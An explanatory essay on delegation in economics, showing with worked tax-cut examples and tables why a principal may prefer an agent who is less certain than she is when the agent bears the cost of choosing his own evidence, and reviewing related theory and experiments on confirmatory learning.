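# When a principal gains from an agent with different beliefs: delegation with costly, flexible learning

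## The delegation problem and its assumptions

In economics, a delegation problem arises when one person, the principal, must leave a decision to another, the agent. The principal cares how the decision turns out, but the agent has the relevant knowledge, or the time and training to get it, so much of the principal's problem is choosing whom to trust. The usual advice is to pick the agent whose views are closest to her own, because an agent who sees things differently will sometimes make choices she would not have made.

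A president, for example, must appoint a minister who will study whether to cut taxes and then decide. She and all the candidates want a strong economy with low inflation, and they disagree only about whether a cut would help. She thinks it 70 per cent likely that it would. Some candidates are more confident, some are less, and some expect a cut to do harm. The delegation problem is whether she should appoint a candidate who shares her estimate.

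*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a president does best to delegate to a minister who leans her way but is less sure than she is, rather than one who shares her beliefs exactly. This holds provided that the minister bears the cost of learning and can choose what kind of evidence to gather. With two options, the best minister's odds are the square root of hers, so a president who is 70 per cent sure that one option is better wants a minister who is about 60 per cent sure. A less certain minister investigates more, and when their beliefs differ only slightly, the gain from a better-informed decision always exceeds the harm from his different beliefs.

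Ilinov and colleagues first circulated the paper in September 2022 as a working paper of CERGE-EI, an economics institute in Prague, and again that November in a discussion series of the universities of Bonn and Mannheim. A fuller version is the first chapter of a dissertation by one of the four co-authors, Senkov (2023), *Essays in Strategic Information Provision*. It tests the result under other assumptions about the cost of information and compares the choice of agent with payments and with bans on particular actions. Senkov's abstract attributes the gain to how much an uncertain agent learns. The July 2025 revision of the paper keeps the main finding but shifts the emphasis to "confirmatory learning", an agent's tendency to gather evidence that mostly supports the action he favoured at the start. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, still listed the paper as a working paper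 in October 2025.

Senkov begins with two American presidents who kept people with different views in senior posts. Lyndon Johnson wanted his War on Poverty pushed "full tilt", but Walter Heller, the chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers, argued for fiscal restraint, especially later in the 1960s, though he had helped to design the programme. Ronald Reagan's economic programme clashed from its early days with Paul Volcker's more cautious line at the Federal Reserve, but Reagan renominated him in 1983. These cases are weak evidence, since either president may have had other reasons for his choice, but they illustrate the kind of appointment at issue.

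### Expertise as cheaper learning

Most work on delegation, following a 1980 paper by Bengt Holmström, starts with an agent who already has private information. The president's minister, by contrast, has an opinion at first but no evidence she doesn't already have. He is useful to her because he can get evidence more easily than she can. Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987) gave this setting its name, and *Buying Opinions* (2022) lists them with Lambert (1986) and Osband (1989) as the pioneers of research on principals who hire agents to collect information. In Demski and Sappington's version, the agent chooses among a finite number of possible investigations, and the difficulty is writing his contract.

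Lindbeck and Weibull (2017), in *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation*, studied investors for whom information is costly, with and without an agent to gather it. In two of the three conditions they distinguish, nobody learns anything. The investor stays out when conditions are "sour" and invests blindly when they are "sweet". Similarly, a minister who is sure enough of his opinion will not read the file before deciding.

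Ilinov and colleagues rule out contracts and give the agent complete freedom over what to learn, so the principal's only instrument is her choice of agent. For simplicity, they also assume that her own cost of learning is prohibitive. According to Senkov, the results still hold when she can learn too, as long as her cost of learning is higher than the agent's.

### The order of play

The state is the unknown fact that determines the right action. In the president's example, there are two possible states. A tax cut would help in state r but not in state l. The two available actions are R (cut taxes), which is right in state r, and L (leave taxes alone), which is right in state l. Each person has a prior, the probability he or she gives each state before seeing any evidence. The principal's prior probability of state r is p, which is 0.7 in this example, and the agent's is m.

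1. The principal looks over the candidates, whose priors she knows, and appoints one.
2. The agent chooses a signal and pays for it.
3. He sees the result, revises his prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule, and acts.
4. The action and the state together fix a payoff, which both of them receive.

A signal is any source of evidence whose results are more likely in some states than in others. Suppose the minister commissions a study that favours the tax cut 27 times in 28 if the cut would help, and one time in four if it would not. If he starts with a belief of 0.7 that the cut would help, his posterior is 0.9 after a favourable report and 0.1 after an unfavourable one. This study is much less likely to miss a good tax cut than to pass a bad one. The agent may order any signal, so he chooses how to balance these two errors as well as how much evidence to gather.

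The right action has a payoff of 1, and any other action has a payoff of 0. Economists call these payoffs state-matching. They simplify the arithmetic because the expected payoff equals the probability of choosing the right action. They also make a harmful tax cut and a missed opportunity equally bad, though a real president might well consider one worse than the other.

To solve the game one works backwards, asking what each candidate would study and do if appointed and then letting the principal compare the outcomes. Let P(R|r) stand for the probability that the agent chooses R when the state is r, and P(L|l) for the probability that he chooses L when it is l. The agent picks his signal to maximise

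m × P(R|r) + (1 − m) × P(L|l) − cost of the signal,

while the principal picks her agent to maximise

p × P(R|r) + (1 − p) × P(L|l).

The agent weights the states by his own prior, while the principal uses hers, and he also subtracts a learning cost that she does not. The question is how far one of these differences can offset the other.

The first step is demanding because the principal has to know what each candidate believes. Senkov argues that experts take public positions and have reputations to maintain. The theory also needs a wide range of candidates, and many of the results require every possible prior to be held by at least one of them. Senkov cites a 2021 survey of evidence by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who found that similar experts in similar conditions make extremely different judgements, and that much of the variation is between people. This supports assuming a varied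 field of candidates, but hardly one that covers every possible prior.

### What a signal costs

Ilinov and colleagues model the cost of signals using the theory of rational inattention, in which people can learn anything they like but find attention costly. The theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. Even odds between two states give an entropy of 0.693, the highest possible with two states. Odds of 70 to 30 give 0.611, odds of 90 to 10 give 0.325, and certainty gives zero.

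The entropy cost of a signal is a unit cost, λ (lambda), times the fall in entropy that the agent expects from it. The minister, whose belief is 0.7, expects a favourable report from his study with probability 0.75 and an unfavourable one otherwise. A favourable report would raise his belief to 0.9, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.1. Either would reduce his entropy from 0.611 to 0.325, a fall of 0.286. If λ is 0.455, the study costs him 0.130, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1.

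This cost depends on the learner's prior belief. For a minister who starts at even odds, the same study would bring an expected fall of 0.312 and so cost 0.142. It would be strange for a research firm to charge clients according to their priors, so the cost makes more sense as the agent's own mental work, which is how Senkov interprets it. His trials with other cost functions partly address whether the main result depends on this feature. He finds that the result comes from agents with different priors seeking out different information, not from the prior's effect on the cost.

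The mathematics of the agent's problem comes from Matějka and McKay (2015). They showed that under an entropy cost the best choice rule is a version of the logit, a standard formula for the probability of choosing each option, in which the payoffs and the prior jointly determine the probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) draws attention to an assumption kept in most later work, that the decision-maker has one definite prior and trusts it. The paper relaxes this assumption by modelling a decision-maker who guards against the worst prior in a set around her best guess. The delegation problem keeps the assumption, so a more uncertain agent has a prior closer to even odds but trusts it as fully as a less uncertain agent trusts his.

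### Open disagreement

The president knows what the candidates think but does not change her mind in response. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Posteriors are common knowledge when both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

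Suppose the president and the minister had started with the same prior and reached 70 and 60 per cent by reading different reports. When they compared figures, each would learn something about the reports the other had read. Both would then have reason to revise, and they could not go on openly holding 70 and 60. To model a lasting, open disagreement, Ilinov and colleagues must therefore assume different priors. The president then thinks the minister's 60 per cent is somewhat off and does not treat it as evidence about tax cuts.

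Many economists dislike assuming that people have different priors, and Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a person's utilities and probabilities are both derived from that person's own choices. Economists readily accept that tastes are personal, so their reluctance to say the same of probabilities needs a reason. Morris thought perhaps the most compelling objection to common priors was that apparently rational people disagree in public all the time. Aumann's theorem rules out such disagreement when priors are common, so assuming common priors will leave a good deal of the world unexplained.

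That defence of different priors is fair for people in general but weaker for a shortlist for the finance ministry. Candidates have usually read things that the president has not, so part of the gap between her 70 and a candidate's 60 presumably reflects evidence she ought to heed. Senkov allows that one might be able to rebuild the results with a common prior and private information. A minister could then infer some of what the president knew from her choice of him, and she could exploit his inference. Senkov prefers to leave this out and assumes different priors from the start.

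People with different priors also continue to disagree after seeing the same evidence. If the president and a minister who starts at even odds both read the favourable study and agree on how reliable it is, her belief ends at 0.90 and his at 0.79, though they would choose the same action. The president uses her own prior, as if it were the correct one, to calculate how often a given minister will choose correctly.

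### Why a shared goal is not enough

In this example, the president and the minister share a prior of 0.7, and λ is 0.455. We compare four amounts of study, each of which would leave the minister as sure if the evidence pointed one way as if it pointed the other.

| How sure the minister is when he acts | President's expected payoff | Cost to the minister | Minister's payoff after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
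| 70 per cent (no study) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.130 | 0.770 |
| 95 per cent | 0.95 | 0.188 | 0.762 |
| 100 per cent | 1.00 | 0.278 | 0.722 |

The minister stops studying when he is 90 per cent certain, and given the cost of learning, no other signal would serve him better. The president would have him continue until he was certain. They agree about the goal and the odds, and disagree only about how much he should study, because more study would benefit them both but only he would bear the cost. If she weighed that cost as he does, they would maximise the same objective, and an agent with exactly her prior would be ideal.

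Economists call this moral hazard, and the textbook remedy is to reward the effort. Senkov rules out payments, mainly because nobody could enforce a contract for learning, since neither side could prove how much work the minister had done or what he had concluded. Some institutions also forbid such payments. An order to study harder would fail for the same reason as the contract.

The president can still choose how uncertain the minister is when he starts the job. A minister who starts at even odds and studies until he is 90 per cent sure raises his chance of being right by 40 percentage points, by his own estimate. A minister who starts at 0.7 gains only 20, so the more uncertain minister has more reason to study. He will also use odds that differ from the president's to choose what to study and how to act on what he learns.

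## Why different beliefs only do harm when the information is fixed

The usual advice to pick a like-minded agent comes from work such as Holmström's 1980 paper, *On The Theory of Delegation*, in which the agent already has all the information he will get and the principal worries only about how he will use it. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, point out that in this classical problem only the agent's bias keeps the principal from her ideal outcome, so she wants the bias to be as small as possible.

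Suppose the minister has to choose the size of a tax cut on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best size is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. The president's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen size and the best one. If she decided alone, she would pick 0.5 and expect to lose 0.083. With a minister who knows the best size but always adds 0.1, she loses only 0.01. Her loss rises to 0.04 if he adds 0.2 and to 0.09 if he adds 0.3, at which point she would do better deciding alone. A principal who can cap the agent's choices will tolerate a larger bias, up to 0.5 in Ball and Gao's version of this example, but she still prefers a smaller one.

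Political scientists call the same advice the ally principle, and it may depend on hidden assumptions. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that surprisingly many results about delegation depend on the previously ignored assumption that uncertainty is the same for every policy.

There is some evidence that bias does harm when agents want something different from what their principals want. Ilinov and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2018), who found that managers' biased preferences can explain some poor hiring decisions, and Kennedy (2016), who found that principals take conflicts of interest into account when they choose an expert. The minister shares the president's goal, so we need a separate argument to show that his different beliefs do harm.

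### The argument for shared beliefs

Suppose that every candidate would read the same report before deciding. Everyone agrees on how likely each result is in each state, and no candidate can change these probabilities. After seeing a result s, the president would want to cut taxes if

p × P(s|r) > (1 − p) × P(s|l).

The left side is the probability, in her view, that this result arrives and a cut is right. The right side is the probability that it arrives and a cut is wrong. A minister with prior m makes the same comparison using his own prior:

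m × P(s|r) > (1 − m) × P(s|l).

If m equals p, the two tests are identical, and the minister does what the president would have done with the same report. Her expected payoff from any minister is a sum over the possible results. Each result contributes the left side of her inequality if he would cut taxes after it and the right side if he would not. The aligned minister always picks the larger side, so no other minister can give her a higher total. The argument also holds for many states, many actions and any payoffs, as long as the principal and the agent share those payoffs.

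The president and a minister disagree only about results for which the ratio P(s|r)/P(s|l) lies between (1 − p)/p and (1 − m)/m. Moving m further from p in the same direction widens this gap, so the minister goes against the president's wishes after at least as many results as before. On either side of her prior, a larger difference of opinion can therefore lower her payoff but cannot raise it.

Suppose again that p is 0.7, and that the report is right 75 per cent of the time in either state. A minister who shares the president's prior ends up 88 per cent sure that a cut would help if the report is favourable and 44 per cent sure if it is not, so he follows the report. A minister who starts at 0.6 ends at 82 or 33 per cent and follows it too. A minister who starts at 0.8 is still 57 per cent sure after an unfavourable report, so he cuts taxes either way. Under the president's prior, the first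 two ministers are right with probability 0.75 and the third with 0.70.

The next table gives the same calculation for reports of different quality. Each entry is the minister's accuracy, computed with the president's prior of 0.7.

| Minister's prior | Report right 55% of the time | 65% | 75% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
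| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Nobody beats the aligned minister in any column, though several candidates tie with him. When the report is good enough, everyone in the table follows it, so their opinions make no difference. The minister at 0.6 is close to the president's ideal when ministers choose their own evidence, but here he has no advantage over the aligned minister. He does worse when the report is right 65 per cent of the time, because he drops the tax cut on evidence that the president considers too weak to overturn her own opinion.

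### Agents with different preferences

In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about agents whose goals differ from the principal's. One motivating case is child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm gives each report of maltreatment a risk score. Reports that score above a threshold go forward automatically. A social worker decides the rest using the score and other information. The social worker may know things about a family that the algorithm does not, but may also investigate too rarely because investigations are a burden.

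In Xu's model, the principal and the agent share a prior and see the same public prediction, but the agent also has a private signal. Their payoffs differ, so they need different levels of certainty to act. If the principal would investigate once harm was 50 per cent likely and the social worker only once it was 60 per cent likely, they disagree whenever the probability is between those figures. Xu calls this range the disagreement interval, and defines one agent as more misaligned than another if his interval contains the other's and extends beyond it.

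Xu proves that, for any given signal, replacing an agent with a more misaligned one lowers the principal's payoff or leaves it unchanged. The private signal leaves the agent with one of two beliefs. If neither belief falls in the part of the interval that the new agent adds, he acts as the old one would have. If either does, then at that belief he takes an action that the old agent would have avoided and that the principal likes less.

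This result concerns preferences, but when the signal is fixed we can express a difference in beliefs in the same terms. The president cuts taxes if she is at least 50 per cent sure that a cut would help. The minister who starts at 0.6 cuts them only if the president, having read the same report, would be at least 61 per cent sure, and the minister who starts at 0.8 cuts them if she would be at least 37 per cent sure. An unfavourable report that is 75 per cent accurate would leave her 44 per cent sure. That falls inside her disagreement interval with the 0.8 minister but outside her interval with the 0.6 minister, so only the 0.8 minister does harm with this report.

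Xu also found that when an agent has different beliefs, being better informed can make him worse for a principal who has to delegate. For example, if the 0.6 minister has a report that is right 55 per cent of the time, he ignores it and cuts taxes, as the president would, and his accuracy is 0.70. If the report is right 65 per cent of the time, his accuracy falls to 0.65, because the evidence is now strong enough to change his mind but would not change hers. His accuracy rises again once the report is good enough to persuade them both. If the president can keep the decision for herself, a better-informed minister never hurts her, since she can always act without him.

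### Trusting an agent with any decision

The president has only one decision to hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which mainly concerns delegation to AI systems, examines what it would take for a principal to hand over any decision, whatever the options. A principal "values" an agent if, for every possible set of options, she expects to do at least as well by letting him choose as by picking any one option herself.

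She "totally trusts" him if a second condition holds. Take any quantity X whose value depends on the state, and any number t. On learning that the agent's estimate of X is at least t, her own estimate of X must be at least t as well:

E(X | agent's estimate of X ≥ t) ≥ t.

When the principal and the agent have the same payoffs, the principal values the agent if and only if she totally trusts him. Herrmann and colleagues take this theorem from *Deference Done Better* (2021), where Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues developed it as an account of when to defer to an expert.

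The minister who starts at 0.6 fails the test, even with the report that is right 75 per cent of the time. After an unfavourable result, he is 67 per cent sure that a cut would do harm. If the president learned his belief, she could work out what the report had found, but she would be only 56 per cent sure herself. If parliament rules out the full tax cut, the minister must either leave taxes alone, which yields 1 in state l and nothing in state r, or accept a compromise that yields 0.6 in both states. He would leave taxes alone after an unfavourable report and otherwise take the compromise. This is worth 0.585 to the president, less than the 0.6 she could have had by choosing the compromise herself without reading a report.

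Whenever total trust fails, there is a decision like this one. If the principal's estimate of X would be below t after she learned that the agent's estimate is at least t, the decision is a choice between X and a sure payment just under t. He will take X in exactly the cases where she would rather have the payment. The proof of the other half of the theorem, that total trust is enough for every decision, is longer.

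The condition is even stricter than it looks for an expert who, like the minister, is certain what his own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues explain that totally trusting such an expert amounts to adopting his probabilities on learning them. The president cannot do this if the minister's prior differs from hers, because the same report leaves them with different posteriors unless it settles the question completely. So if the evidence is fixed and fallible, she can trust only an aligned minister with every decision.

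Much of this severity comes from the word "every". Herrmann and colleagues describe a principal who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and will face a bet on it at an unknown price. Her agent will come to think rain is either 60 or 40 per cent likely. She considers him so underconfident that learning he had settled on 60 would make her certain of rain, and learning he had settled on 40 would make her certain of a dry day. She never loses by letting him decide whether to take the bet, whatever the price. Yet if the bet costs 0.9 and pays 1, he will refuse it even when he thinks rain is 60 per cent likely, though she would accept it if she knew his opinion.

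Herrmann and colleagues also prove a version of the result for agents with different values. Across a sufficiently rich range of decisions, the principal values delegation only if the agent shares every strict preference between two actions that she would have after learning his beliefs and values. They conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment, but that a principal can reasonably delegate particular kinds of decision to a considerably misaligned agent who is accurate enough. The president is delegating only a particular kind of decision, so a minister who fails the test of total trust may still be worth appointing. The test also compares him with the president acting alone, not with the other candidates.

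### What the agent knows

All these results take the agent's information as fixed. In Xu's model, nobody chooses how accurate the agent's private signal is. In Dorst and colleagues' theorem, the experts have a fixed opinion in each state, regardless of the stakes or how much work they want to do. Under these conditions, an unusual opinion can change only how an agent uses his evidence.

When an agent has to gather the evidence himself, his opinion may also affect how much he gathers. Che and Kartik (2009) found in *Opinions as Incentives* that a greater difference of opinion gives an adviser more reason to gather evidence. In our example, each minister estimates how much a report that is right 75 per cent of the time would raise his chance of a correct decision. The 0.6 minister's estimate is 0.15, and the 0.7 minister's is 0.05. This difference doesn't help the president while the report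 is free. If the report cost the minister 0.1, only the 0.6 minister would buy it, and his accuracy would be 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the minister who agreed with the president.

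## How an agent learns when he can choose his evidence

A minister's prior affects whether he buys a ready-made report and how he acts on it. If he can instead commission any study he likes, as in the model of Ilinov and colleagues, his prior also affects what he tries to learn.

### One finding for each action

A minister choosing between two actions needs a study with only two possible findings. Suppose two equally likely findings would both lead him to cut taxes, one leaving him 80 per cent sure that a cut would help and the other leaving him certain. If the researchers simply told him "cut" in both cases, he would be 90 per cent sure. He would act as before and be right just as often, but the study would cost him less, because he pays for the uncertainty it removes. With separate findings, his remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy, would be 0.500 after one and zero after the other,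 an average of 0.250. With the merged finding it would be 0.325, so the simpler study removes less.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, prove the general result that, under an entropy cost, a person who learns optimally takes each action at only one posterior. They also explain that if someone learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, the entropy cost is proportional to the number of questions he expects to ask. A minister who distinguishes two findings that lead to the same action therefore asks questions whose answers he will not use.

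His problem reduces to choosing two posteriors, one at which he will cut taxes and one at which he will leave them alone. By Bayes' rule, the two must average to his prior, because he can't expect evidence to move his opinion in a particular direction.

### How sure to become

One way to find the best pair is to score each possible posterior. The score is the minister's chance of being right if he acts on that belief, plus λ times the belief's entropy. Remaining entropy adds to the score because removing it would lower his payoff by λ per unit. His payoff from a study is the average score of the posteriors it leads to, minus λ times the entropy of his prior. He can't change his prior, so he wants the highest average score. The table shows some scores when λ is 0.455.

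| Belief that a cut would help | Chance of being right | λ × remaining entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.315 | 0.815 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.278 | 0.978 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.228 | 1.028 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.148 | 1.048 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.090 | 1.040 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 |

The score is highest at two beliefs, 0.9 and 0.1, which score equally because the two actions are symmetrical. Beyond either point, extra certainty costs more than it is worth. The best possible study therefore always leaves the minister at one of these two beliefs, and any minister whose prior lies between them can commission such a study.

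In general, the peaks are where the odds in favour of one state are x = exp(1/λ), so the two posteriors are x/(x + 1) and 1/(x + 1). Here x is 9, and a lower λ would make it larger. Higher stakes have the same effect because, as Matějka and McKay point out, multiplying every payoff by some number is equivalent to dividing the cost of information by it. If a right decision paid 2 instead of 1, x would be 81 and the minister would study until he was almost 99 per cent sure.

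A minister who starts at 0.95 does best to learn nothing, because no mixture of 0.9 and 0.1 averages to 0.95 and any other study would lower his average score. A minister learns only if his prior odds, m/(1 − m), lie between 1/x and x. When x is 9, he learns nothing if his prior is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

### How often he is right in each state

Let b be the minister's own estimate of the chance that he will end up cutting taxes. His posteriors must average to his prior, so

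b × x/(x + 1) + (1 − b) × 1/(x + 1) = m,

which gives

b = (mx − (1 − m)) / (x − 1).

The probability that he cuts taxes and is right to do so is b × x/(x + 1). Dividing this by m, the probability that a cut would help, gives his precision in state r:

P(R|r) = x(mx − (1 − m)) / ((x² − 1)m).

His precision in state l is the mirror image:

P(L|l) = x((1 − m)x − m) / ((x² − 1)(1 − m)).

Senkov derives the same expressions from Matějka and McKay's logit rule. The 2022 text by Ilinov and colleagues has a misprint in the denominator of an earlier formula for state r, but its final formulas agree with these. Outside the learning range, the formulas give values below zero or above one. There, the minister always takes his favoured action, so his precision is 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

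The table shows the results of the formulas when x is 9. The last column gives the amount of information the minister acquires, measured by the expected fall in the entropy of his beliefs. The unit is the nat, which is used when entropy is calculated with natural logarithms.

| Minister's prior | Precision if a cut would help | Precision if it would do harm | His own estimate of the chance he will cut taxes | Information bought (nats) |
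|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.625 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.964 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.984 | 0.563 | 0.875 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The row for 0.7 describes the study we met at the start.

### Why a confident minister mostly confirms his first opinion

The ministers in the first four rows start with very different opinions, but they all stop at 0.9 or 0.1. We can call this the constant-posterior property. When ministers choose their own studies, the prior affects how often they reach each stopping point, but not where those points are. The property doesn't hold when everyone reads the same report, because ministers with different priors then end at different posteriors.

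A minister who starts at 0.8 needs only weak evidence to reach 0.9. In the study he chooses, a favourable finding is 2.25 times as likely when a cut would help as when it would do harm, which raises his odds from 4:1 to 9:1. Moving from 0.8 down to 0.1 takes much stronger evidence, so an unfavourable finding is 36 times as likely when a cut would do harm as when it would help. He puts the chance of receiving weak support for his first opinion at 87.5 per cent, and the chance of receiving a strong reason to abandon it at 12.5 per cent.

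He also gathers about half as much information as a minister who starts at even odds, because he has less to gain from it. Senkov explains that an agent cares more about precision in the state he thinks more likely, because he expects to need it there. So the 0.8 minister almost never misses a good tax cut, but he lets through 44 per cent of bad ones. When a president chooses a minister, she must weigh this imbalance against how much he will learn.

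### Confirmation without faulty reasoning

The minister in this model chooses his evidence selectively but interprets it correctly. Because his studies support him seven times in eight, a critic might accuse him of confirmation bias, but that term often also covers misreading evidence. If his prior is sound, he is right nine times out of ten when his belief reaches 0.9. On average, he expects his studies to leave his confidence unchanged, because 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8, which is his prior.

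A minister who misread evidence might explain away part of the unfavourable finding, end up with a belief of 0.6 instead of 0.1, and cut taxes anyway. Only the unfavourable finding can change his decision, so if he always dismissed it, the study would be worth nothing to him or to the president.

It can be hard to tell the two kinds of minister apart from their opinions alone. Many experiments have found that people who disagree can move further apart after seeing the same evidence, and some researchers took this as a sign that people bend evidence to fit their views. Benoît and Dubra (2019) argue in *When do populations polarize?* that, in those experiments, we should often expect polarisation even from unbiased people who follow Bayes' rule.

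In the model in *Inattention and belief polarization* (Nimark and Sundaresan, 2019), rational people choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe (the confirmation effect). People with more precise beliefs also choose less informative signals (the complacency effect), and those who are sure enough choose signals that tell them nothing. Together, the two effects can eventually divide people who started out identical into two groups at opposite extremes.

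The tax example shows how such a division can last. Suppose a tax cut would help, and many ministers start at even odds and commission separate studies. About nine in ten will end up assigning a probability of 0.9 to the cut helping, and the rest will assign 0.1. If the stakes and the cost of information stay the same, neither group will want to study further, so about one minister in ten will remain wrong.

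Nimark and Sundaresan also found that the complacency effect does not always hold when the cost of information is proportional to the fall in entropy, as it is here. It does hold in the minister's problem if we measure information in nats, as the last column of the table shows. But we can't assume that a more confident expert studies less in every decision and by every measure of what he learns.

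### When to look for contrary evidence

The minister is unusually free because he can order a study with any pattern of errors. Someone who must choose between existing sources may do better to look for evidence against his opinion. Che and Mierendorff (2019) analysed a choice of this kind, and *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information* (Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova, 2025) builds on a special case of it.

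An expert divides his attention over time between two sources. One can prove that the state is r, and the other can prove that it is l. If the state is the one a source can prove, the proof arrives at a random time; otherwise it never arrives. The only drawback of learning is delay, because the expert would rather have his payoff sooner.

For a middle range of impatience, the expert's best policy is to watch only the source that could prove him wrong. The longer that source produces no evidence, the more confident he becomes, and eventually he acts without proof. A more patient expert will, at some beliefs, look for proof of what he already thinks, because he can wait for certainty. The less patient expert wants the absence of evidence to strengthen his opinion so that he can act soon.

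Looking for contrary evidence has similar results to confirmatory learning. With a discount rate of 1 and no conflict of interest, Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova's formulas imply that the expert acts once his belief in one state reaches 0.75. If he starts at 0.6, he looks for proof of the other state until he finds it or his belief reaches 0.75. The chance that he reaches 0.75 is 0.6/0.75, or 80 per cent, so he usually keeps his first opinion. Like the 0.8 minister, he has a good chance of getting weak support for his opinion and a small chance of getting a powerful refutation.

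Zhong (2022) studied a learner who acquires information over time and, like the minister, can choose any kind of signal. This learner deliberately seeks support for his belief, because the best signal is one that confirms it strongly enough for him to act at once. If that signal doesn't come, he loses confidence as he waits, whereas Che and Mierendorff's impatient expert gains it. So even if we know that an expert learns optimally, we can't predict which sources he will consult without knowing which ones exist and what he loses by waiting.

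### How people choose between biased sources

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) tested whether people can tell when to consult a source that shares their leaning. They asked 344 people to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of 20 green and orange balls, and paid $10 for a correct guess in a randomly chosen round. Everyone knew the mix of colours. Before guessing, each person chose one of two computerised advisers, whose error rates were shown on the screen.

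In six rounds, the advisers sometimes reported the wrong colour. The green-leaning adviser always said "green" when the ball was green, but said "orange" only 70 per cent of the time when it was orange. The orange-leaning adviser did the reverse. In another six rounds, the advisers never reported a wrong colour but often reported nothing. The orange-leaning adviser revealed 70 per cent of orange balls and 30 per cent of green ones, and the green-leaning adviser did the reverse.

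Suppose that 70 per cent of the balls are green. If advisers can be wrong, someone who uses the green-leaning adviser well guesses correctly 91 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent with the orange-leaning one. If advisers are never wrong but sometimes silent, the figures are reversed. In both cases, a person with the better adviser is right about every green ball and 70 per cent of orange ones. A confident minister chooses the same pattern, with high precision in the state he expects and lower precision in the other.

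People chose the better adviser 64 per cent of the time when advisers could be wrong and 52 per cent of the time when advisers could be silent, the latter barely better than chance. They understood the task, since they chose correctly 89 per cent of the time in control rounds where one adviser was plainly more informative.

Most of the mistakes followed a rule. Charness and colleagues matched 70 per cent of people to one of four patterns, allowing for up to two lapses in 12 rounds, compared with under 8 per cent of simulated people who chose at random. Of those matched, 35 per cent chose optimally, 35 per cent always picked the adviser who leaned their way, 17 per cent always picked the adviser who leaned against them, and 13 per cent picked whichever adviser was more likely to settle the matter for certain. The published article, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2021), also reports strong evidence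 of confirmation-seeking.

In half the sessions, Charness and colleagues then assigned advisers to people instead of letting them choose. People of every type learned more from the better advisers, so an inability to use those advisers doesn't explain why people had avoided them. Errors in people's beliefs about the colour of the ball also explained little of their choice of adviser. Surveys suggested that they were following rules of thumb they thought were good. Nobody had a reason to care whether a ball was green, so people can't have sought confirmation out of attachment to an opinion, as they might in politics. However, they got no feedback between rounds, whereas an experienced official may have learned which of his sources make false claims and which leave things out.

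This makes it hard for a president to judge candidates by what they read. If the sources can be wrong, an optimal learner and a habitual confirmation-seeker will both choose the one biased toward what they already believe. She could tell them apart only by watching them choose among sources that leave things out.

Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found another departure from the theory. When one source was more reliable than the other, people tended to consult it even if their prior was so lopsided that the other source would have been more informative. They suggest that people give too little weight to their prior and follow simple rules, such as consulting the more reliable source. An expert who did this would choose much the same evidence whatever his opinion, so he would show less of the tilt that the model predicts.

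### Whether people stop at the same beliefs

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) gave its subjects more freedom than a choice between two advisers, and closer to the minister's freedom to design a study. The subjects, students in New York, could look for as long as they liked at a screen with 100 red and blue balls before choosing an action whose payoff depended on how many were red. They could be certain of the number if they counted, and the only cost was time and mental effort, which is also how Senkov interprets the cost of learning.

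In one experiment, Dean and Neligh tested whether people adjust what they learn at all. There were two equally likely states, and 28 people chose between a safe option and a risky one that paid slightly more in the second state and less in the first. So little was at stake that finding out the state was hardly worth the effort. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid a lot in the first state and nothing in the second. If people's information had been fixed, this could not have made either of the original options more popular. But in the second state, the share choosing the original risky option rose from 28 to 56 per cent. The new option gave people a reason to find out the state, and some of them discovered that the original risky option was best.

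A second experiment, with 52 people, varied the reward for a correct answer. Accuracy was 67 per cent at the lowest reward and 75 per cent when the reward was 19 times as large. For 81 per cent of people, the results were consistent with weighing the benefit of information against some cost. The results did not fit an entropy cost, however. Someone who is 67 per cent accurate at the lowest reward has odds of about 2 to 1 of being right. With an entropy cost, the highest reward would raise those odds to the nineteenth power, and mistakes would almost disappear. The average exaggerates the failure if people's costs differ, but comparisons within individuals also count against an entropy cost. Dean and Neligh found 66 cases out of 221 in which a person's accuracy rose significantly too slowly with the reward, and only eight in which it rose too fast. In the published article, Dean and Neligh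 (2023) still conclude that costs are not proportional to the fall in entropy.

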